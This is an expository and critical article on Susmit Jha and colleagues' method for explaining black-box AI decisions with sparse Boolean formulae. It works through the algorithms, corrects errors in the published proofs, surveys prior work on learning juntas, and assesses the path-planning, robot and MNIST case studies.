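# Susmit Jha's method for explaining AI decisions with sparse Boolean formulae

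## Posing an explanation as a formula to be learned

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that aims to give people usable reasons for what an automated system decides. Many of its methods score the inputs to show which pixels or measurements weighed most in a decision. The computer scientist Susmit Jha and four co-authors instead proposed explaining decisions with a short formula in propositional logic, which joins true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". A user asks why a system produced some output. Without looking inside the system, a program then runs it many times on selected inputs, records the outputs, and builds a formula that answers the question.

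Jha wrote his doctoral thesis at Berkeley on program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from examples or specifications. According to his own page, *Susmit Jha*, he moved to SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, in October 2016. He came from the United Technologies Research Center in Berkeley, where his co-authors Tuhin Sahai, Vasumathi Raman, Alessandro Pinto and Michael Francis worked. He became a technical director at SRI. According to DARPA's profile *Susmit Jha*, he joined that agency, the research arm of the US military, as a program manager in August 2025.

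The five presented the idea at the NASA Formal Methods Symposium in May 2017, in *On Learning Sparse Boolean Formulae for Explaining AI Decisions*. ("Formal methods" are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software and hardware.) That paper has one search algorithm, a form of binary search. The fullest account of the method is the longer version, *Explaining AI Decisions Using Efficient Methods for Learning Sparse Boolean Formulae* (2018), which went online at the *Journal of Automated Reasoning* on 29 November 2018 and into print in 2019. In it, Jha, Sahai and colleagues (2018) add a second algorithm, which searches by random walk. Jha alone wrote a summary, *Logic Extraction for Explainable AI*, for a 2019 workshop on formal methods and machine learning. It restates the definitions and both algorithms and refers readers to the earlier papers for the full analysis and the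 experiments.

### A question the logs cannot answer

The motivating example is a path planner that uses A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard algorithm in robotics and games for finding the shortest route through a network of points. Jha and colleagues use it to find the shortest path from the lower right corner to the upper left of a 50 × 50 grid, where some cells hold obstacles.

A* keeps a queue of candidate cells. For each cell n in the queue it computes

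totalCost(n) = partialCost(n) + guessCost(n),

where the first term on the right is the cost of the best route found so far from the start to n, and the second is an estimate of what remains, such as the straight-line distance to the goal. At every step A* takes the cell with the lowest total out of the queue, works out whether going through it gives its neighbours a cheaper route, and puts those neighbours into the queue. It stops when the goal itself has the lowest total. If the queue runs empty first, no path exists.

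Three cells on the map, X, Y and Z, lie off the path that A* finds, and a user might ask why the path does not go through each one. For Y, the reason is in the log of the run, which shows that Y entered the queue and A* discarded it because of its cost. X and Z never entered the queue, but a person looking at the map would give a different reason for each. Obstacles cut Z off completely, while the path could have gone through X at a higher cost.

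The log does not distinguish X from Z because A* adds a cell to the queue only when it processes one of that cell's neighbours. A* never adds Z, because no route leads to a neighbour from which it could step into Z. It would eventually have added X, but it reached the goal first and stopped. Neither cell appears in the log, so telling them apart requires computation that the planner did not need to do.

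This particular puzzle has an easier solution than the one Jha and colleagues propose. A program could start at the lower right corner and mark every cell it can reach, which would include X but not Z. This takes almost no time on 2,500 cells. But someone has to know that the system is a path planner and that they should check reachability, and the next system would need a different check. Jha and colleagues want a procedure that works without such knowledge.

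Jha and his colleagues give three reasons for treating the AI system as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. First, its internal states may mean nothing to the user. The fact that X never entered the priority queue is useless to someone who has not studied A*. Second, efficient algorithms avoid deducing whatever they do not need, so the record of the run may not contain the facts needed to answer a question, as with X and Z. Third, a working system, such as a self-driving car, combines many learned and hand-written components. Modelling each of them explicitly would be impractical, but running the whole system on a new input is easy.

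### The vocabulary, the inquiry and the oracle

Jha and colleagues also imagine a passenger in an autonomous taxi who asks why the car did not take the Bay Bridge and hears that there is too much traffic on it, or an accident on the ramp. A reduced version of that case is enough to fix the terms. Suppose that five yes-or-no statements describe the situation the taxi's route planner faces:

- r₁: traffic on the bridge is heavy
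- r₂: there is an accident on the ramp
- r₃: it is raining
- r₄: the battery is less than half full
- r₅: it is a weekday

Suppose also that the planner avoids the bridge exactly when r₁ or r₂ is true. The passenger does not know this rule, and the program that has to produce the explanation is not given it.

Each of the five statements is an atomic proposition, or variable. An explanation's vocabulary is the set of n propositions it may use, so here n = 5. The planner's real inputs may well be numbers, such as the average speed on the bridge, which can be turned into propositions with a threshold ("below 20 km/h"). Users or developers can supply the propositions. Jha and colleagues also suggest extracting them automatically from the conditions that control the flow of the system's code, but the code isn't available if the system is a strict black box.

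The inquiry, written φ_Q, is the user's question turned into a statement about the output. In the taxi example, it is "the route does not use the Bay Bridge". Its vocabulary, V_Q, is separate from the explanation's vocabulary, V_R. On the A* grid, V_Q contains one proposition per cell, "this cell is on the path", and a user can combine several to ask about a whole region. V_R contains propositions of the form "this cell holds an obstacle". Because V_R has no proposition for "unreachable", the explanation for Z can only name the obstacles that matter, and the user has to see on the map that they form a wall.

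The learner gets its labels from an oracle, a procedure that takes one input, runs the AI system on it, and checks whether the inquiry's statement holds of the output. The input is labeled positive if the statement holds and negative otherwise. For example, when traffic is heavy and the other four propositions are false, the planner routes the taxi around the bridge, so the label is positive. When all five are false, the taxi takes the bridge, so the label is negative. One such run is a query, though Jha and colleagues mostly call it an example. The number of queries is the natural measure of how much work the method requires, since each one means running the whole system again.

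An explanation, φ_R, is any formula that joins propositions from V_R with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Definition 1 in the journal article distinguishes two grades:

- φ_R is a *necessary and sufficient* explanation when φ_R ⇔ φ_Q, meaning that the formula is true on exactly those inputs for which the inquiry's statement holds.
- φ_R is a *sufficient* explanation when φ_R ⇒ φ_Q, meaning that whenever the formula is true, the inquiry's statement holds too. The statement may also hold for other reasons.

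For the taxi, r₁ ∨ r₂ is necessary and sufficient. The proposition r₁ alone is sufficient, because heavy traffic always keeps the taxi off the bridge, but not necessary, because an accident would do the same. On a day with heavy traffic and no accident, r₁ is also the explanation the passenger wants. The formula r₁ ∧ r₃, "heavy traffic and rain", is also sufficient even though the rain is irrelevant, which is one sign that the definition alone does not pick out good explanations.

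Both conditions range over every possible input, and no one can run a large system on all of them. If someone could write the whole system in logic, a satisfiability solver (a program that searches for assignments that make a formula true) could look for explanations directly. Jha and colleagues consider this infeasible for large AI systems, so they use a probabilistic version, which requires only that the relation between φ_R and φ_Q hold with at least a confidence κ that the user sets, for example 0.9. The task then becomes one that learning theorists had studied for decades, in which a learner must identify an unknown Boolean function (a rule that gives true or false for each combination of true and false inputs) by choosing inputs and reading the labels that an oracle returns.

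### Why the formula has to be short

Without further assumptions, learning the formula is infeasible for any sizeable vocabulary. Five propositions allow 2⁵ = 32 inputs. A Boolean function can label each input true or false independently of the rest, so there are 2³² possible functions, about 4.3 billion. A learner that has queried 31 inputs still knows nothing about the last one's label and has to query that input too.

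In general, n propositions give 2ⁿ inputs and 2^(2ⁿ) functions. The 50 × 50 grid has one obstacle proposition per cell, so there are 2²⁵⁰⁰ inputs, a number with 753 digits, and 2^(2²⁵⁰⁰) functions. Jha (2019) gives this last figure as the number of possible explanations on the map in the slides for *Logic Extraction for Explainable AI*.

The solution is to assume that most of the vocabulary does not matter. A variable is relevant if changing it alone changes the oracle's answer on at least one input. In the taxi example, r₁ (heavy traffic) is relevant because making it true changes the label when the other four propositions are false. Changing r₁ has no effect when there is an accident on the ramp, so a learner who tries a single change and sees no effect has not shown that the variable is irrelevant. Changing r₃, r₄ or r₅ never affects the label. A formula's support is the set of its relevant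 variables, here {r₁, r₂}. A formula with at most k relevant variables is called k-sparse, or a k-junta in learning theory, so the taxi's formula is 2-sparse.

If a learner knew that only r₁ and r₂ mattered, it would have four combinations of their values to label. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible functions, and four queries would identify the right one. The same would be true if the vocabulary held 2,500 propositions instead of five, since the other 2,498 wouldn't affect the answer. Jha uses this count in his slides to restate the difficulty as finding which two variables matter.

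Counting the possible functions suggests that learning a sparse one need not take many queries. Of the 16 functions of two given variables, ten depend on both, four on only one, and two are constant. The taxi's five propositions therefore allow 112 different functions with at most two relevant variables (ten for each of the ten pairs, two for each single variable, and the two constants), out of 4.3 billion functions in total. For 2,500 propositions, the number with at most two relevant variables is about 31 million. Each query returns one yes or no, and 25 such answers can in principle distinguish up to 33 million possibilities. For a fixed k, the information a learner needs therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of n, whereas without sparsity it grows with 2ⁿ. This count does not determine which queries to make, so the two search algorithms are needed to choose them.

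Jha and colleagues assume that real explanations are this short. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two accounts, and point out that other methods of interpretable machine learning make the same assumption. One of their examples is LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple model to a system's behaviour around a single data point and keeps only the k features that matter most. Jha's slides put the assumption as a rule of thumb: "Explanations are often short and involve only few variables". The journal article calls the sparsity of explanations an "observation" but gives no proof or measurement, so it is better read as an assumption. Occam's razor can help someone choose between formulae that fit the oracle's answers equally well, but it gives no reason to expect that the system's behaviour depends on few inputs.

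Path planning is a doubtful case for the stronger kind of explanation, one that is both necessary and sufficient. If any cell of the grid may hold an obstacle and the inquiry is "the path does not go through Z", such an explanation would have to mention most of the 2,500 cells. On a map that is solid obstacle except for one winding corridor from start to goal through Z, an obstacle in any corridor cell leaves no path and so changes the answer. Every cell in that corridor is therefore relevant, and the corridors on other such maps together cover most of the grid. A sufficient explanation can be much shorter, because a ring of obstacles around Z keeps the path out of it whatever the rest of the map looks like, and a formula naming that ring needs only a handful of variables.

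## Finding the variables that matter

Jha and colleagues first find the support of the formula, which is the harder part, and then work out how its variables combine. Their first algorithm relies on the fact that if two inputs get different labels, at least one of the variables on which they differ is relevant. Changing those variables one at a time turns one input into the other, so the label has to change at some step.

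### Halving the distance between two inputs

Algorithm 1 in Jha and colleagues' journal article works as follows:

1. Query random inputs until two of them get different labels. If m samples in a row all get the same label, treat the function as constant and stop.
2. Build an input halfway between the two. It takes its values from one input on half of the variables where they differ, and from the other input on the rest. Query it.
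3. The new label matches one of the two old ones. Replace that old input with the new one. The pair still has different labels, but its Hamming distance (the number of variables on which the inputs differ) is about half what it was.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the pair differs on a single variable, which must be relevant.
5. Fix that variable at true and run the whole procedure on the remaining variables. Then do the same with the variable fixed at false.

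The article's worked example is the formula x₁ ∨ x₂ over five variables, which has the same form as the taxi planner's rule. The search for the two variables takes seven queries:

| Query | x₁ x₂ x₃ x₄ x₅ | Label | Where the input comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T F T F F | positive | random |
| 2 | F F F T T | negative | random; differs from query 1 on x₁, x₃, x₄, x₅ |
| 3 | T F T T T | positive | x₁, x₃ from query 1; x₄, x₅ from query 2 |
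| 4 | T F F T T | positive | x₁ from query 3; x₃ from query 2 |
| 5 | F T T T T | positive | random, with x₁ fixed at false |
| 6 | F F T F F | negative | random, with x₁ fixed at false; differs from query 5 on x₂, x₄, x₅ |
| 7 | F T T F F | positive | x₂ from query 5; x₄, x₅ from query 6 |

Queries 2 and 4 differ only on x₁, so x₁ is relevant. Queries 6 and 7 differ only on x₂, so x₂ is relevant too.

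The algorithm still has to check that no other variable matters. It samples with x₁ true, then with x₁ false and x₂ true, and then with both false, and in each case all the labels are the same. At ten samples per check (the number the formula for m gives here), this adds 30 queries. The total of 37 is more than the 32 possible inputs, so with five variables, trying every input would take fewer queries.

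The method saves more queries as the vocabulary grows. Each halving query cuts the distance roughly in two, so a search over n variables takes at most log₂ n queries, rounded up (Lemma 3 in the article states this as O(ln n)). For 2,500 variables, that is 12 queries. The same formula would then require at most two searches of 12 queries and five rounds of ten samples, or 74 queries in total, out of 2²⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs.

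The procedure assumes that the halfway input exists. On the A* grid it always does, because any cell can hold an obstacle regardless of what the other cells hold. But propositions that come from thresholds can constrain each other. For example, no real input makes "speed below 20 km/h" true and "speed below 40 km/h" false. Jha and colleagues suggest using a satisfiability solver to generate the halfway input. A solver can detect an impossible combination if it is given the constraints between the propositions, but the article's analysis does not cover cases where no halfway input exists.

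Algorithm 1 returns only the set of relevant variables, but by the time it finishes it has also learned the formula. Its recursion traces a decision tree, which tests one variable at each fork and gives a label at the end of each branch. In the example, the tree tests x₁ first. If x₁ is true, the label is positive, and if it is false, the tree tests x₂. Joining the positive branches with "or" gives x₁ ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₂), which simplifies to x₁ ∨ x₂. After a full recursion, a separate phase for learning the formula therefore needs no more queries to the oracle and can only shorten the formula.

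Shortening may be worthwhile because the tree's size depends on which variable the samples happen to reveal first. For the rule "if x₁ then x₂, else x₃", a tree that starts with x₁ contains three tests, while one that starts with x₂ contains five.

### How many samples are enough

Stopping after m identical labels is the only point at which Algorithm 1 can go wrong. Lemma 1 sets the number at

m = 2ᵏ ln(1/(1 − κ)),

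where κ is the confidence the user asks for. With k = 2 and κ = 0.9 this is 9.2, so ten samples. With k = 10 it is about 2,360.

The formula is right, but the printed proof is wrong in two places. It states that the set of inputs being sampled has at most 2ᵏ members, when at the start it has 2ⁿ. It also reverses an inequality, which makes 2ᵏ ln(1/(1 − κ)) an upper bound on m instead of a lower bound.

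A short argument justifies the formula. Suppose the function is not constant on the inputs being sampled. Then at least one combination of values of the relevant variables gives a different label from the starting input's. There are at most k relevant variables, and a random sample sets each to true or false with equal probability, so it contains that combination with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ. The probability that none of m samples contains it is at most (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−m/2ᵏ). Requiring this to be at most 1 − κ gives the formula. The formula does not depend on the size of the vocabulary, because irrelevant variables do not affect whether a sample contains the combination.

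To compute m, however, the user needs an upper bound on k before the search, and the article doesn't explain how to choose one for Algorithm 1. If the bound is too low, the algorithm can miss every relevant variable. For example, if the true rule is a conjunction of ten propositions and the user assumes k = 2, ten random inputs will all come out negative about 99% of the time, and the algorithm will then find no relevant variables.

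Learning theorists have dealt with this problem in several ways. *Attribute-Efficient Learning in Query and Mistake-Bound Models* studies a setting in which the learner is given the number of relevant variables. Feldman (2007), in *Attribute-Efficient and Non-adaptive Learning of Parities and DNF Expressions*, mentions a "guess-and-double" technique, in which the learner tries larger and larger bounds on that number. This works well when an approximately correct formula is enough, but it helps less in finding the exact support. For example, "always negative" agrees with the ten-proposition rule on all but one input in 1,024, so a random test would rarely expose the error.

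The confidence κ also applies to each round of sampling separately, whereas Jha and colleagues apply it to the support as a whole. A full recursion can include up to 2ᵏ − 1 rounds in which a relevant variable remains to be found, and any of them may miss it. The combined risk is modest. After j variables have been fixed, at most k − j relevant ones remain but m stays the same, so the chance of a miss in each round is at most (1 − κ) raised to the power 2ʲ. There are at most 2ʲ such rounds. For κ = 0.9, the risks add up to 0.1 + 0.02 + 0.0004 + …, or about 0.12, so the search finds the whole support with probability at least about 0.88 if the bound on k is correct.

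The total number of queries follows from the shape of the tree. It can have almost 2ᵏ forks, each with a search of about log₂ n queries, and up to 2ᵏ branch ends, each with m samples. Apart from constant factors, that makes

2ᵏ ln n + 2²ᵏ ln(1/(1 − κ)),

which Jha and colleagues simplify to O(2²ᵏ ln(n/(1 − κ))). Theorem 1 prints the factor as 2ᵏ, but its own proof arrives at 2²ᵏ, and Theorem 3 uses the larger figure.

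A rule that is true when an odd number of ten variables are true has a tree with 1,024 branch ends, and checking them at κ = 0.9 takes 2.4 million queries. A conjunction of ten variables has only 11 branch ends, which take about 26,000 queries. Extending the vocabulary adds far fewer queries, since going from 2,500 propositions to 2.5 million adds only ten to each search.

### A random walk that is too short

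The journal article's second algorithm changes one variable at a time. Jha and colleagues picture the inputs as the corners of an n-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two inputs that differ on a single variable. Algorithm 2 starts at a random corner. At each step it picks one of the n variables at random, flips it with probability ½, and otherwise stays where it is. If the label changes, the variable it has just flipped is relevant. It records that variable and starts counting steps again. It gives up after

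L = 2ᵏ · 2k²(1 + log k) · log(n/(1 − κ))

steps without a change. Since k is unknown, the user runs the algorithm with k = 1, then 2, and so on, until it finds no more variables.

(The article also prints the last factor as log(k/κ), which cannot be right, because a higher confidence would then require fewer steps.)

By Theorem 2, the total is at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ · 2k²(1 + log k) · log(n/(1 − κ)) queries. This bound is logarithmic in n, like the one for binary search, but smaller by a factor of 2ᵏ divided by a polynomial in k. Jha and colleagues therefore present the walk as the method that needs fewer queries, and they report that it did in two of their three path-planning examples.

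A small counterexample shows that the bound does not hold. Suppose only one of 1,000 variables is relevant, and κ = 0.9. With k = 1 and natural logarithms, L = 4 ln(10,000), or about 37 steps. The walk finds the variable only if it picks it, with probability 1/1,000, and then flips it, with probability ½. Each step therefore succeeds with probability 1/2,000, so the probability of success within 37 steps is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)³⁷, or about 1.8%, rather than the 90% the user asked for.

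The walk needs about 4,600 steps to reach 90%. With 10,000 variables, it needs about 46,000, while the formula allows 46. Binary search solves the 1,000-variable case with at most 25 queries: five samples to find a pair with different labels, ten queries to narrow down the variables on which the pair differs, and five samples on each side to confirm that no other variable matters.

The mistake is in Lemma 2, which estimates how long the walk takes to reach a nearly random input. Jha and colleagues treat this as the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to see every coupon in a set at least once. Their coupons are the k relevant variables, and they give the chance of drawing a new one, when j − 1 have already turned up, as (k − j + 1)/k. But the walk picks from all n variables, not just the relevant ones, so the chance is (k − j + 1)/n. They repeat the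 error in the next part of the proof, where they give the chance of picking a particular relevant variable as 1/k instead of 1/n. The notation may have contributed, since the lemma defines k as the size of V_R, which everywhere else is the full vocabulary of n propositions.

On average, only k of every n steps in the walk pick a relevant variable, and the other steps cannot change the label. The walk therefore needs about n/k times as many steps as it would if it picked only relevant variables. For a fixed k, the number of steps grows in proportion to n, so a more careful analysis could not recover the logarithmic bound.

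Learning theorists already knew of this limit. Feldman noted in 2007 that when the examples come from a random walk on the Boolean cube, it is impossible to learn "anything non-trivial" attribute-efficiently, meaning with a number of examples that does not grow polynomially with n. Jha still repeated Lemma 2 and the claim of logarithmic growth in the 2019 workshop summary.

### What learning theory already had

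Jha and colleagues describe their work as the first to use sparsity as a structural assumption for learning Boolean formulae. The claim may be fair among the formal synthesis methods that the passage compares, but the assumption was already more than 25 years old in learning theory. They cite earlier research on learning Boolean formulae, but none of the work on k-sparse functions, which learning theorists call k-juntas.

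Blum, Hellerstein and Littlestone addressed the same problem in *Learning in the Presence of Finitely or Infinitely Many Irrelevant Attributes* (1991). According to Feldman's account of the journal version, they learned parity functions (which depend on whether the number of true variables is odd or even) by first identifying the relevant variables and then running a simple learner on those alone. Feldman adds that the later algorithms for finding relevant variables all used binary search between a positive and a negative example. Jha and colleagues' method also finds the relevant variables first and then learns on those alone.

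Algorithm 1 as a whole also has a close precedent. In a short note from 2003, Avrim Blum, in *Open problem*, offered cash prizes for progress on learning juntas from random examples, where the learner cannot choose its inputs. The best method then known took time of roughly n^(0.7k). If the learner can choose, Blum remarked, the problem is easy: "walk" a positive and a negative example together until one relevant variable emerges, put it at the top of a decision tree, and repeat for each subtree. Blum thought this would make "a good homework question". Bshouty and Costa (2017), in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, call the binary search step folklore, and include a proof only for completeness. ("Membership queries" are queries to an oracle on inputs of the learner's choice.)

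Their paper appeared in the same year as the first version of Jha and colleagues' method and gives much better bounds. The table omits constant factors and uses δ for the permitted probability of failure, which corresponds to 1 − κ.

| Method or limit | Number of queries |
|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 2ᵏ log n + 2²ᵏ log(1/δ) |
| Best randomized method in Bshouty and Costa, for δ ≤ 1/k | k log n + 2ᵏ log(1/δ) |
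| Lower limit for any randomized method | k log n + 2ᵏ |
| Deterministic method, with no chance of failure | k 2ᵏ log n |

Bshouty and Costa's randomized method saves queries by reusing their results. Algorithm 1 draws new samples at every fork and branch end, and it may search for the same variable again in many parts of the tree. Their method draws a batch of random inputs at the start and keeps the labels. To find the next relevant variable, it looks in the batch for two inputs with different labels that agree on every relevant variable found so far, then runs a binary search between them. It also sorts the variables at random into k³ groups and gives every variable in a group the same value, so most of the search is over k³ groups rather than n variables. For k = 10, the leading factor falls from about a million (2²⁰) to about a thousand (2¹⁰).

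The deterministic method removes the confidence parameter. It uses a fixed list of inputs in which every set of k variables takes all 2ᵏ combinations of values. Bshouty and Costa also explain why a deterministic learner needs such a list. If some k variables never took a certain combination, and every answer was negative, the learner could not distinguish a function that is always false from one that is true only for that combination.

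No method can avoid the factor of 2ᵏ for arbitrary k-juntas. *Quantum Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas* (2007) gives a lower bound on the order of 2ᵏ + log n queries for conventional computers, even if the learner may be wrong on a fifth of all inputs. But as many queries as Algorithm 1 makes are enough to learn a much larger class of functions. In *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries*, Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon (2019) learn any decision tree of depth d with about 2ᵈ log n + 2²ᵈ queries, leaving out factors polynomial in d. Such a tree can test almost 2ᵈ different variables, whereas a d-junta depends on at most d. Guijarro, Lavin and Raghavan (1999) had already shown, in *Exact learning when irrelevant variables abound*, how to construct the smallest possible tree in polynomial time when the number of relevant variables is at most proportional to log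 n.

Jha and colleagues' contribution is therefore mainly to apply this kind of search by connecting it to an oracle that runs an AI system and checks a user's question against its output. They also point out that a user who wants only a sufficient explanation does not need the whole tree, so after each search the algorithm can continue from just one of the two final inputs. It should continue from the positive one, since the negative one leads to conditions under which the inquiry's statement is false. This takes at most k searches and k + 1 rounds of sampling. In the worked example, the positive input has x₁ true, every further sample is positive, and the algorithm stops with x₁ alone. The taxi passenger's explanation is then "heavy traffic on the bridge", and the algorithm stops before it finds the accident on the ramp.

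## Building the formula, and the case studies

Jha and colleagues use Algorithm 3, which comes from Jha's earlier research on program synthesis, to build the formula from the relevant variables. They then try the whole method on a path planner, a team of robots and a classifier of handwritten digits.

### Ruling out rival formulae

Algorithm 3 starts with one random input and its label. It proposes a formula φ_c that fits the labels so far, then looks for a rival φ_a that also fits them but means something different. Two such formulae must disagree on at least one input, called a distinguishing input. A satisfiability solver can find one by searching for values that make

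(φ_c ∧ ¬φ_a) ∨ (φ_a ∧ ¬φ_c)

true. The algorithm queries that input, and whichever label comes back refutes one of the two formulae. It stops when it can find no rival.

In the taxi example, the search has found r₁ (heavy traffic) and r₂ (an accident on the ramp), which leaves 16 possible functions. One possible run goes as follows:

| Query | r₁ | r₂ | Label | Formulae compared | Ruled out | Functions left |
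|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | F | positive | none (random input) | none | 8 |
| 2 | T | T | positive | r₁ and ¬r₂ | ¬r₂ | 4 |
| 3 | F | T | positive | r₁ and r₁ ∨ r₂ | r₁ | 2 |
| 4 | F | F | negative | r₁ ∨ r₂ and "always true" | "always true" | 1 |

The run needs all four combinations of r₁ and r₂. Jha and colleagues describe 2ᵏ queries as the worst case and add that a small set of inputs is usually enough. But if every Boolean function of the k variables is a candidate, all 2ᵏ queries are always needed, because each label fills in one line of the truth table and only halves the number of functions that still fit. With ten relevant variables, that takes 1,024 queries. A program could sometimes save a query by using the result of the search. After query 3, for example, the only other function that still fits is "always true", which the program could rule out because it ignores both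 of the variables that the search found relevant.

The algorithm comes from program synthesis, where it makes more sense to expect that a few queries will be enough. In *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010) used distinguishing inputs to build loop-free programs from a library of components. The library limits which programs are possible, so one label can rule out a large share of them. The paper won a Most Influential Paper award at the International Conference on Software Engineering ten years later.

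One of its applications was malware whose writers had deliberately made the code hard to read. The analyst runs the malware as an oracle and synthesizes a simpler program that behaves the same way. *Sciduction* (2012) includes an example in which a loop full of nested conditions multiplies a number by 45. The synthesized replacement does this in four steps. It shifts the number left by two binary places, adds the original number, shifts that sum left by three places, and adds the unshifted sum. Synthesizing it took less than half a second.

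Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, recommend distinguishing inputs when a complete specification is missing or hard to check against. Explaining an AI system is such a case, since the only specification of the right formula is the system's own behaviour. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (2020) refines the choice of input by giving priority to those that separate the current candidate from the most plausible alternatives. *CodeARC* (2025) sets a similar task for language models, which must reconstruct a hidden program by choosing inputs and observing its outputs.

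Algorithm 3 also relies on the search having found every relevant variable, but a search for a sufficient explanation stops earlier. In the taxi example, it stops after finding only r₁. The label for "no heavy traffic" then depends on whether the input also includes an accident. If it does, both labels are positive, and Algorithm 3 returns "always true". Keeping the other variables at the values they had when the search found r₁ would prevent this, but Jha and colleagues do not specify how to set those variables.

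### The path planner

For the A* study, Jha and colleagues define one explanation variable per cell of the 50 × 50 grid, but they list only 177 variables, which is the number of obstacles on their map. The queries were presumably versions of this map with some obstacles removed and none added. They asked why the path avoided a strip of cells near each of the points X, Y and Z, and set κ to 0.9. In the table, (i, j) is a cell's position on the grid.

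| Strip the path avoids | Sufficient explanation found | Binary search | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Z: i from 25 to 50, j = 40 | obstacles at (42, 32) and (37, 32) | 48 queries, 2 min 4 s | 65 queries, 2 min 56 s |
| Near X: i from 0 to 20, j = 44 | obstacles at (2, 17) and (2, 18) | 57 queries, 2 min 44 s | 38 queries, 2 min 18 s |
| Near Y: i from 0 to 5, j = 5 | obstacles at (4, 17) and (4, 18) | 45 queries, 1 min 48 s | 37 queries, 1 min 15 s |

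In the motivating puzzle, obstacles cut Z off, while X was reachable at a higher path cost. The formulae do not convey this difference, because each one contains just two obstacles. The two for Z are five cells apart, so they do not form a wall that a user could recognize on the map. If they were sufficient in the strict sense, the path would still avoid the strip after someone cleared the other 175 obstacles. A single run of A* would test that, but Jha and colleagues do not report one, nor do they test any formulae on fresh inputs in the other two studies.

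The counts for binary search are about what Algorithm 1 should need. Two searches over 177 variables take at most 16 queries, and three final rounds of ten samples bring the total to 46. Finding each starting pair takes a few more samples.

The random walk's query counts are harder to explain. Jha and colleagues present it as the method that needs fewer queries, but it needed 17 more than binary search for Z. Over all three inquiries, it made 140 queries to binary search's 150. Its counts are also surprisingly low. If only two of the 177 variables matter, the walk takes 531 steps on average to flip both. Even if the half of its steps that change nothing require no query, that is about 265 queries. The chance of flipping both within the reported counts is about 9% for Z, 4% for X and 3% for Y, or roughly one in 8,000 for all three. The printed stopping rule for k = 2 also requires about 400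 further steps without a change of label before the walk can end.

There are several possible reasons. The path may depend on many more obstacles than the two in each formula, in which case the walk would come across a relevant one sooner. Jha and colleagues may have stopped the walk, or stopped counting, once it found two variables. Their program may have differed from the printed algorithm in some other way. Or the result may be due to chance, since the article reports only one run per inquiry. The article gives too little detail to decide between these explanations.

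### Robots that swap destinations

The second study used a control program for four robots, each initially assigned its own area to reach. Doors between the areas open and close, and the robots may swap destinations in response. In the example, robots 1 and 2 swap, and so do robots 3 and 4. All four reach their final areas after 24 time steps. An explanation can mention whether each of four doors was closed at each step, so there are 96 variables.

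Jha and colleagues used only binary search here. After 7 runs and 0.76 seconds, it returned "the bottom door was closed at step 3" as the explanation for why robot 1 ended up in area 2. After 6 runs and 0.61 seconds, it returned "the top door was closed at step 4" as the explanation for why robot 3 did not end up in area 3.

These answers are the reverse of what Jha and colleagues' description of the example suggests. In that description, robots 1 and 2 swap because the top door closes, and robots 3 and 4 swap because the bottom door closes. The labels may have been mixed up, or one pair's swap may have affected the other pair, but Jha and colleagues do not mention the discrepancy in the article.

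Jha and colleagues needed few runs because they started from the original sequence of door movements and a sequence in which no door moved, instead of sampling at random. One binary search over 96 variables takes at most seven queries, so the reported runs probably cover only the search. Such a search proves that one door's state at one moment is relevant, but not that closing the door then is sufficient whatever the other doors do. The stated confidence of 0.9 has no basis without further sampling.

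### A 4 that the classifier reads as a 9

The third study used MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. The classifier finds the nine stored images most similar to a new one and assigns the most common label among them. It misread one image of a 4 as a 9 because six of the image's nine closest matches were 9s.

Jha and colleagues had the oracle label an altered image positive if fewer than six of its nine neighbours were 9s. Five votes out of nine are a majority, so an image could get a positive label while the classifier still read it as a 9. The resulting formula explains a drop in the number of votes for 9, which may or may not be enough to correct the mistake. It therefore doesn't necessarily identify the parts of the image that lead the classifier to read it as a 9.

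Each variable was a block of 4 × 4 pixels, made either completely dark or completely clear. Jha and colleagues list 576 of them, but only 49 such blocks fit in an image of this size without overlapping. Allowing overlapping blocks in every possible position would give 625. If blocks overlap, some of the halfway images cannot exist, because a pixel shared by two blocks cannot be both dark and clear.

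The researchers started the search from the misread 4 and the most similar 9. The 4 is negative under the oracle's rule because its count is exactly six, and the 9 would normally be negative too. The article does not explain where the search got its positive input, or give the formula, the number of relevant variables or the number of queries. It has pictures of the relevant blocks, with values the researchers picked by hand, and of two combinations of blocks that each count as a sufficient explanation.

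The measurements are of running time, in seconds, at five levels of confidence:

| Confidence κ | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 112 | 156 | 228 | 308 | 510 |
| Random walk | 46 | 61 | 78 | 212 | 485 |

The walk was more than twice as fast as binary search at a confidence of 0.80, but only 5% faster at 0.99. Its time grew more than tenfold over that range, although the printed formula for its length predicts an increase of about 40% for a fixed k. Binary search took 4.6 times as long at 0.99 as at 0.80, while the formula for the number of samples predicts at most 2.9 times. Random variation between runs could account for part of the difference, but it can't be estimated without repeated runs. Jha and colleagues conclude that the method is suitable for confidence as high as 0.99. Runs at that setting finished within nine minutes, but they did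 not test whether the resulting Boolean formula is right 99% of the time.

### How much the experiments can support

The three case studies cover one map, one robot scenario and one misread digit. To convey the difficulty of the task, Jha and colleagues list the "number of possible explanations" in each: 1.9 × 10⁵³, 7.9 × 10²⁸ and 2.5 × 10¹⁷³. These figures equal 2¹⁷⁷, 2⁹⁶ and 2⁵⁷⁶, which are the numbers of possible inputs. The number of possible formulae is far larger. The robot figure also conflicts with the rest of its row, which lists 78 explanation variables, while the text implies 96.

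Enumerating every input is a weak standard of comparison. A more realistic alternative for the planner would be to remove the 177 obstacles one at a time and see which removals change the answer. At the reported speed of about 2.6 seconds per query, this would take around eight minutes, compared with two or three for binary search. It would miss obstacles that matter only in combination, but the comparison would show what the more elaborate method gains. Jha and colleagues did not try this, or compare their method with LIME or any other explanation method. They expect the explanations to make intelligent systems easier for people to understand, but they did not show them to any users.

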